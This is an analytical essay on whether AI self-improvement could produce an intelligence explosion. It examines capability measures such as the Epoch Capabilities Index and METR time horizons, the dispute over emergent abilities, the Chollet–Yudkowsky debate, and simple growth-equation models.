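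Thorstad is more persuasive when he objects to talk of "orders of magnitude". Some defenders of the runaway argument expect machines to become a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people, and he asks what would be multiplied. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad wants anyone who makes such a claim to name a sense of "intelligence" in which it is true, and to explain why more of it would bring a matching increase in the ability to design machines, or godlike powers.

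It is hard to find a scale that supports ratios and also measures an ability that matters. Transistor counts have a true zero and produce enormous ratios, but they don't measure how good a machine is at research, which matters much more and for which nobody has a ratio scale. Superintelligence itself doesn't require ratios, so this complaint doesn't count against it.

Even on a ratio scale, "faster and faster" is ambiguous. If a quantity goes from 2 to 4 and then to 8, its absolute growth increases, but its relative growth stays the same because it doubles both times. Exponential growth therefore speeds up only in absolute terms. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

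### Infinity by a fixed date

One kind of explosion depends much less on the choice of scale. *Singular growth* is growth which, in a mathematical model, passes every finite level before a fixed date. Suppose that a capability *A* after *t* years is

*A* = 10 / (10 − *t*)

Suppose a measure of intelligence starts at 1 and reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years. Its logarithm to base 10 goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The logarithm rises far more slowly, but it also passes every level before ten years are up. The same is true of the square root, the logarithm of the logarithm, or any other rescaling that preserves the order and has no upper limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in one always means unlimited growth in the other. Growth that is singular on one measure is therefore singular on every similar measure, and on the same date. This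 means that the most extreme version of the runaway argument, which predicts singular growth, depends least on the choice of units.

But the singularity disappears on a scale with a ceiling. If *A* in this example determines a test score as it does in the table, the score reaches 100 per cent after ten years.

Conversely, a modest improvement can look like a singularity. Suppose an AI assistant gets 10 per cent of its jobs wrong, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of jobs per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and infinite after ten. Yet the assistant has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of job, which may be very easy. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for a singularity that exists only because of how we measure. He warns that something similar could happen with measures of computing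 efficiency. An AI with unlimited efficiency might still do badly at tasks where the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically.

Nobody can observe a quantity going to infinity. Researchers can only check which curve best fits the scores of a limited number of models. The result depends on which scores they use, and two dominate the discussion.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

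The ECI addresses a practical problem. A single benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both find it far too hard, or between two that both find it trivial, and most benchmarks go from too hard to trivial within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues describe how to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is roughly

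score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. If capability and difficulty are equal, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in the original study were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can still be compared with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, because other models were tested on some of each.

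This is an interval scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number and dividing the slopes by it. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of the unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer-science research, uses a similar method but places the model Kimi K2.7 at zero, which doesn't mean that Kimi has no ability. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 174 is 44 points higher than a score of 130, but it is meaningless to call it 34 per cent higher.

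According to Epoch AI, going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This assumes that all benchmarks share the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. A different curve would give somewhat different intervals for the same data.

You can turn the ECI into a ratio scale only by stipulating a formula for capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define capability as *e* to the power of the ECI. By that definition, a model seven points ahead of another is about 1,100 times as capable, and at the recent rate of progress seven points take about six months. They note that the strength of the feedback loop in their model doesn't depend on this definition. But a claim that a machine is "1,000 times smarter" can depend entirely on which formula is chosen.

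The index has other weaknesses. It reduces each model to a single number, although models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, points out that the index uses each model's best score on each benchmark in any setting. The index therefore describes models at their best rather than in ordinary use. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI admits may inflate some scores.

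The scores of the leading models have also become less certain since late 2024. Few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the best models, and a score near 0 or 100 per cent is a poor measure of a model's capability. In Epoch AI's data, the 90 per cent uncertainty interval is about 3 points wide for o1, a leading model of December 2024, and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Many older and weaker models have even wider intervals, such as GPT-4, at about 9 points. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch refits the whole index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new fitting method intended to estimate the uncertainty better.

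### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tries to measure capability in a more familiar unit. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly

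chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It isn't how long the AI works, since an AI may finish a four-hour task in minutes. You can also ask for an 80 per cent success rate, which gives a much shorter horizon.

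Hours have a true zero, so time horizons are on a ratio scale, and a horizon of eight hours is twice a horizon of four. But this ratio compares task lengths, and it doesn't imply that the system with the longer horizon is twice as intelligent, or that an eight-hour task is twice as hard as a four-hour one.

The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85 per cent of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to an exponential rise in the time horizon, like the straight line and the exponential in the first table.

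| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |
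| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 174 | – |

The ECI values up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI, the one for Astra from Lee, and the one for Claude Fable 5.2 from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The horizons come from METR, and those up to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Neither measure captures everything the other does. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus has a horizon about one and a half times as long.

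The dashes mark where METR's method stops working. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that METR's current tasks can't give reliable results beyond that. Those tasks therefore can't show whether the horizon is now growing steadily or explosively. Longer tasks are expensive because somebody has to pay skilled people to do them.

Ord sees a deeper limitation in the time horizon that longer tasks wouldn't remove. Like the average number of jobs between failures, it can become infinite when a system merely stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task, at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems.

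### Straight lines and sudden jumps

The best evidence on whether progress has become explosive comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The study compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early part of a data series, checked how well the curve predicted the following months, then repeated this with more of the series. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

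On the first three measures, two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, although there was little data from before reasoning models. Several curves that bend upwards fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. It also warned that the three measures showing an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

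Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. If a 5-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon went from roughly tripling every year to growing eightfold. An explosion would appear on the ECI scale as a line that keeps getting steeper, but these estimates describe two straight lines with a single bend between them.

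The latest record might be the start of another bend in the trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If the frontier had risen from Claude Fable 5's score at 14 points a year, it would have reached about 168 in November, so the new model is perhaps five months ahead. But the uncertainty intervals are more than 6 points wide, so one such score can't show that the trend has changed.

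Individual benchmarks can make the difference between two models look much larger. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 mini is only about 3 ECI points ahead of a version of GPT-5 nano, but it solves 19 per cent of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, while the nano version solves 8 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, is the most striking recent example. The player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6), 30.16 per cent in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7 per cent in September (GPT-6 Astra). The same three models score 155, 162 and 166 on the ECI.

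Part of the difference comes from the scoring. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. An AI scores 25 per cent on a level if it needs twice as many moves as a person, and 1 per cent if it needs ten times as many. If a system completed every level equally efficiently, a score of 0.50 per cent would mean it needed about 14 times as many moves as a person, 30.16 per cent about 1.8 times, and 62.7 per cent about 1.3 times. Real systems also fail some levels completely, so these figures are only illustrations. The scoring exaggerated the jump, but even measured in moves, this would be a huge improvement in a few months.

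The 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Changing the software around one model raised the score by more than Claude Opus 5 gained over Opus 4.6. ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can go from hopeless to competent at a particular kind of task within six months, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving in general.

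### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about jumps like this for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if small models lack it and larger models have it, so it couldn't have been predicted from the small ones. GPT-3, for example, got almost no simple arithmetic right at smaller sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The paper lists dozens of such cases. If abilities can emerge this way, a dangerous one might appear without warning.

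Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

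| Symbols right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but its score seems to rise suddenly near the end. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jump in GPT-3's score became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

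Later work supports a more mixed view. In their work on general factors in language models, Ruan and colleagues found that many supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from weaker models. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tasks models stay at the level of guessing until their general ability to predict text passes a threshold, even when the marking gives partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained the same small models many times with different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The chance of learning the skill changed gradually as the models got bigger, although any single series of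 models could show a sudden jump.

Partial credit is better for predicting progress because it reveals improvement before the first complete success. But smooth progress can still have sudden consequences, because real outcomes often depend on complete success. An AI that can do nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack, for example, won't break in until it can also do the last one.

Thorstad accepts that emergence is real but thinks it gives the runaway argument little support by itself. The known cases are jumps from useless to decent in particular skills, such as arithmetic. A leap to superintelligence would be a jump in nearly all skills at once, to far beyond the human level.

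### Jumps in older technologies

Sudden progress has happened before, though rarely. AI Impacts, a research group, examined 37 technological trends to see how often progress had suddenly jumped. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), the group reported ten jumps that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps, but the group had deliberately looked for trends likely to contain them, so the share among technological trends in general is probably lower.

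The most extreme case was the atomic bomb, which equalled about 7,000 years of previous progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive. Other cases were the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the discovery in 1987 of materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. The steamship *Great Eastern*, completed in 1858, is also on the list because of its size, but it failed commercially as a passenger ship, which shows that a jump on one measure needn't change much else.

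Measuring a jump in years of progress avoids the problem of units, but the result still depends on which curve you expected growth to follow. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year to reach 1,024, and then suddenly jumps to 32,768. The jump equals five years of progress if you expected the doubling to continue, but 62 years if you expected the quantity to keep growing by 512 a year, as it did last year.

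### Doublings of world output

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano defined suddenness in terms of world output, which avoids having to measure intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Economists disagree about how to correct output for changing prices, but it has a true zero, so "doubling" has a much clearer meaning for an economy than for a mind.

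Christiano's slow takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought slightly weaker AI systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived.

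The definition's weakness is that economic growth may lag behind advances in AI. Companies take time to adopt new tools, and a system could become dangerous before it has much effect on world output. When Christiano warned about loss of control in September 2026, the world economy was growing far too slowly to double in four years.

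## Whether a single mind can design a better one

Even if a machine can be more intelligent than a person, it might be unable to build a machine more intelligent than itself. The best-known critic of this step in the runaway argument is François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library and the ARC-AGI tests. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. He made a fuller case in the essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (November 2017), and Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

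Chollet later weakened the claim in his title by changing "impossibility" to "implausibility". In the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*, he also calls his view an intuition and says he isn't trying to prove anything.

### Brains, bodies and surroundings

In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. In another clip, he says people wrongly think of it as a property of the brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it expects hands that grab and eyes that move with the head. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. Improving only an AI's "brain" would therefore be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods.

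Yudkowsky agrees that no mind can work without an environment, but says this doesn't establish how much experience a mind needs. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he asks, "So what?" People already drive cars and have walked on the Moon, although evolution prepared them for neither. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument here.

An AI that designs other AIs would work among code, research papers and computers, and it already has access to all of them.

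Chollet once cited the no-free-lunch theorem to deny that general intelligence exists, but he now accepts that it does. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (Fast Company Middle East, March 2026), he said that "a human is generally intelligent" and that AI models aren't. He said models know more than any person but are very bad at recombining their knowledge in new situations. He blamed the whole approach behind them, and designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 to expose the weakness. AI scores on those games rose steeply over the next six months, so the weakness was less permanent than he had suggested. But he had said in advance that even a near-perfect score wouldn't mean human-level intelligence, because each game takes minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. His objection is now that machines lack an ability, which engineers may find a way to supply.

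### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if intelligence alone determined what people achieve, the people with the highest IQs would have taken over the world. But many brilliant people never solve an important problem. Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees in a blog post about the essay that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. He cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked as a clerk.

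Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and he can't have had complex mental mechanisms that other people lack. If a mechanism needs ten inherited parts and half the population carries each one, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Evolution can't refine something that works so rarely, so complex mechanisms have to be almost universal. We can therefore learn little about what a very different mind could do by comparing geniuses with ordinary people.

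He then asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and no chimpanzee has ever built a rocket, but humans reached the Moon.

This refutes the claim that the best humans mark the limit of intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that greater intelligence produces fast results. People have had roughly modern brains for at least 200,000 years and were hunter-gatherers for nearly all of that time. Their brains made rockets possible, but the long delay shows that something else determined when rockets were built.

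### The argument from culture

Chollet thinks most of human ability lies in culture and tools. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers were intelligent, but they didn't know how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo, a local fern, and eating it without that preparation probably harmed them.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in the New Yorker in 2021 (quoted in Choe Lab, 2021). He says that people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but have better mental tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and use them to invent still better ones. He concludes that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisations, not individuals. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use the word "techne" for the ability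 to solve problems using tools and technology. They expect machines to overtake us over a long period instead of all at once, because people differ more in techne than in intelligence.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero. People built up their knowledge of Go over more than two thousand years, and nobody could rediscover it alone and then beat the masters. AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and surpassed every human player. So a machine can sometimes do without culture. But every game of Go has a clear winner under the rules, and a player can repeat the test as often as needed. The Yandruwandha had no such clear and repeatable test when they were learning to prepare nardoo.

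The language models that came later provide a better reply. They learn from a large part of what people have written, so each new model starts with much of our culture instead of reinventing it. Their training data usually includes the kind of instructions that Burke and Wills lacked. They lack knowledge that nobody has put online. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that exists only on paper.

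Chollet also argues that no human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, despite billions of attempts. He thinks only civilisation could do it, and that a superhuman AI would be as helpless alone as we are. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the same argument would count against solving any unsolved problem, such as building an aeroplane in 1900, when billions of people had already lived without building one.

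Yudkowsky adds that Chollet relies on a hidden premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem civilisation has already worked hard on. Chess and Go programs show that this premise is false, so the objection is sound. But neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo Zero designed a better program, and in 2017 Yudkowsky had no example of a program that had. He is also right that it hardly matters whether the designer is one agent or a hundred, because the runaway argument works equally well if a large group of AI systems designs the next generation.

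### Whether science progresses in a straight line

Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. Science does this, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. But he says science consumes exponentially growing resources and makes only linear progress. For example, we didn't understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940.

Chollet supported this in 2012 with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact they can achieve with that effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and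 said that growing resources only cancel it out.

Chollet's numbers don't show an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. The second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first, but the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. In his set-up, the total impact of the first *n* researchers works out to about 816√*n*. This predicts 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three, close to what he found. Under a square-root law, four times the effort gives twice the total, so exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the growth rate. Progress later slows further, and it stops because he assumed a fixed number of discoveries, which fifty researchers would exhaust.

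Chollet's model of a self-improving AI has a similar problem. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but its impact is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. If each has half the impact of the one before, their total impact can never exceed twice that of the first. The AI stagnates because this assumption puts a ceiling on its progress. Chollet admits that progress could still be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries remain.

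He now cites a 2018 study by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to judge the importance of past discoveries. The ratings rose little or not at all over the decades, although the number of scientists grew enormously. The study is evidence that discoveries take more effort than they used to. It can't show that progress is linear, because asking which of two discoveries matters more only gives a ranking.

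Barak disagrees with Chollet and thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has been slow, but blames human bureaucracy. Chollet also claimed that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. He is wrong about this general claim because, as Yudkowsky points out, world GDP has grown roughly exponentially for two centuries. Neither side has a good enough measure of scientific progress to settle the disagreement about science.

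Chollet's other argument is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In the AI Podcast clip he imagines a device that accelerates more the faster it goes, but air resistance keeps it from ever reaching infinite speed. Yudkowsky replies that a limit can still be high, since a supernova isn't infinitely hot but you can't survive it in a fireproof suit. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress would be about fifty times faster. Whatever the exact figure, Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design would imply almost no gain, which is hard to believe.

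### Hanson's many small innovations

Robin Hanson had made a more careful version of this argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He accepted that growth could become much faster, but doubted that one project could outrun everyone else. He argued that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by many people, and that each innovator depends on the rest of the economy for tools, ideas and customers.

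Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its tools are good enough to take over the world. He said an investor should be very sceptical, because such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. His real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to become better at developing such tools. The ideas spread to everyone and changed the world, but the team never took it over.

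Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, whereas an AI could improve itself. He also doubted that AI projects would share as much as ordinary companies do, because a component from one kind of artificial mind might be useless in another. As a precedent for one group leaving the rest behind, he cited our ancestors, who developed technology without chimpanzees getting any share of it.

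So far Hanson has been mostly right about sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how smaller companies train their models on the output of larger ones, sometimes allegedly without permission. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. Hanson expected a large stock of detailed knowledge to matter more than any clever general design, but a fairly simple design proved able to learn that knowledge in bulk. None of this tests Yudkowsky's main prediction, because people still direct the research.

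### What thinking can't find out

Critics of the runaway argument often say that a superintelligence would still have to do experiments. Kelly (2017) calls the opposite belief "thinkism" and says nobody could cure ageing or build a working fusion reactor just by thinking about experiments already done.

Some problems can be solved by thinking alone. The rules of Go determine which moves win, and the axioms of mathematics determine which proofs are valid, so a player or mathematician with enough time needs no further facts. AI can also practise these problems very quickly, because a computer can check the answers. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of training.

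Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with some disease die within five years, and a new drug might reduce this to 8 per cent. You need to follow about 3,200 patients in each group for five years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A cleverer researcher can't calculate the result in advance if nobody knows everything the drug does in the body. But cleverness still helps a great deal, because the researcher might choose a better drug, so that the trial can be smaller, or find a blood test that predicts deaths years earlier.

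Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence can extract far more from existing data than people do. In a 2008 story, he claimed that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might, but it could not choose between general relativity and Newton's theory without better measurements, because their predictions about an apple differ by far too little for any webcam to detect.

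Protein folding shows that AI can go far beyond existing measurements, but that someone has to make those measurements first. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman AI might solve protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved one part of the problem in 2020, by predicting the shapes of most proteins in far less time than laboratory work takes. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that people had measured over decades.

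AI research lies somewhere between Go and medicine. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks it is surprisingly similar to mathematics because both reward great persistence in trying many easy ideas. But most ideas about AI, unlike proofs, have to be tested on a computer, and large tests are slow and expensive. Even so, the need for experiments is a much better objection to the claim that a machine could quickly master biology than to the claim that it could quickly improve its own software.

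### Chaos

Some predictions are beyond any mind, however intelligent. If you start with 0.274913 and repeatedly multiply by ten and drop the whole-number part, you get 0.74913, then 0.4913, and so on. The rule is simple, but each step uses up one decimal place. If you measured the starting number to six places, you know nothing about the result after six steps. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely lets you predict only six more steps.

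Systems like this are *chaotic*, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ and grows in proportion to e^(λ*t*), it reaches the largest size you can tolerate, Δ, after a time

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Greater intelligence may help you build better instruments and so reduce δ. But because of the logarithm, each tenfold reduction in δ extends the forecast by the same amount.

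The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this sensitivity to small differences, known as chaos, around 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with 0.506 instead of 0.506127 and soon got completely different weather. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend useful daily forecasts by up to five days, and that forecasts can't ultimately reach beyond about two weeks. Chaos helps explain why the gains in weather prediction that Thorstad cites have been only linear.

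Hector Zenil of King's College London allows for such limits in his definition of superintelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a system that makes flawless predictions wherever prediction is possible. Such a system couldn't plan the next fifty years of world politics in detail. But control often doesn't require prediction. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by measuring the temperature and reacting. Chaos rules out omniscience, but it doesn't stop a machine from designing a better machine or adjusting its plans as events unfold.

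### Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that nobody will ever build a machine with human-level general intelligence, let alone a superintelligence. Engineers would need a mathematical model of the human mind that a computer can run. But the mind belongs to a complex system, whose parts keep changing how they interact and whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings. They say no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.

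*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* discusses a milder version of the argument, in which we currently lack the necessary mathematics. This would only support the conclusion "not soon", since somebody might develop the mathematics later, while Landgrebe and Smith need to support "never".

Calling the brain a complex system is reasonable, but the rest of the argument is doubtful. Chaos may well prevent any simulation from predicting what a particular person will do next month, but an artificial mind doesn't have to copy a particular person. A weather simulation produces realistic storms even when it can't predict where the real ones will be.

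The idea that engineers need a model of the mind is weaker still. Mounk points out in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that if AI had depended on understanding the brain, we couldn't have built even the early version of ChatGPT. Developers instead let a network adjust itself until it performed well. Wright compares this training to evolution, which produced human intelligence without any mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith also devoted a chapter to arguing that machines would not master human language, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They can still say that chatbots don't truly understand what they write, but that objection, like Crane's, is about minds and not abilities. Their case for impossibility therefore fails, although this doesn't prove that present methods will succeed.

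### Copies as a civilisation

If Chollet is right that only a civilisation can design a greater intelligence, AI systems might be able to form a civilisation of their own. Educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and each child has to start from the beginning. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with all the original's knowledge. The copies can divide up the work, write down their results and read one another's. As far as numbers, speed and written memory go, a few million copies could already do much of what Chollet says a civilisation does.

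But Chollet points out that researchers spend more time communicating as their number grows, and a thousand of them form 499,500 different pairs. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human groups combine their abilities badly, and expects AI systems to do better because they could exchange information much faster. But the game is also a reason not to estimate what a group of AI copies could do by multiplying their number by the ability of each. Naam has argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

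Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a million copies estimate how promising an idea is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent estimates. Human civilisation contains people with different educations and interests, and some of its best ideas came from people who nearly everyone thought were wrong. Developers can give copies different instructions or train them on different data, but nobody knows how much of that variety this would replace.

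More output won't help if most of it is poor. In May 2024, Chollet said that using language models to produce a hundred times more papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison 2024). His warning is fair for bad papers, but it applies much less to proofs or programs that a computer can check.

A civilisation also has to keep what it learns. When one copy of a model makes a discovery, the other copies don't automatically gain access to it. Somebody has to put it in their instructions, store it where they can retrieve it, or train it into the next model. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is working on this problem. According to The Decoder, he wants to build a system that adds the abstractions it discovers to a library, improves through experience, and speeds up science. That is compatible with his 2017 essay, in which he expected AI to help improve AI but denied that this would lead to an intelligence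 explosion.

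## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about the fourth step of the runaway argument, which concerns what happens when AI repeatedly improves AI. Each round of improvement makes AI better at research but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. A single equation can describe both outcomes, depending on whether the gains outweigh the growing difficulty.

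### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let *A* be the capability of the best AI system, on some scale with a true zero. Suppose that its growth depends only on how large it already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

The left side is how much *A* grows per year. The constant *k* sets the overall speed and is unrelated to the *k* of Yudkowsky's uranium pile. The *growth exponent* *p* determines how strongly capability feeds back into further growth.

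If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain. The percentage growth rate then stays constant, so growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the gain, and the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with *A*. With *k* = 1 per year and *A* = 1 at the start, the equation gives these values:

| Years | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
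|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases look much alike. After five years, one of them has reached infinity.

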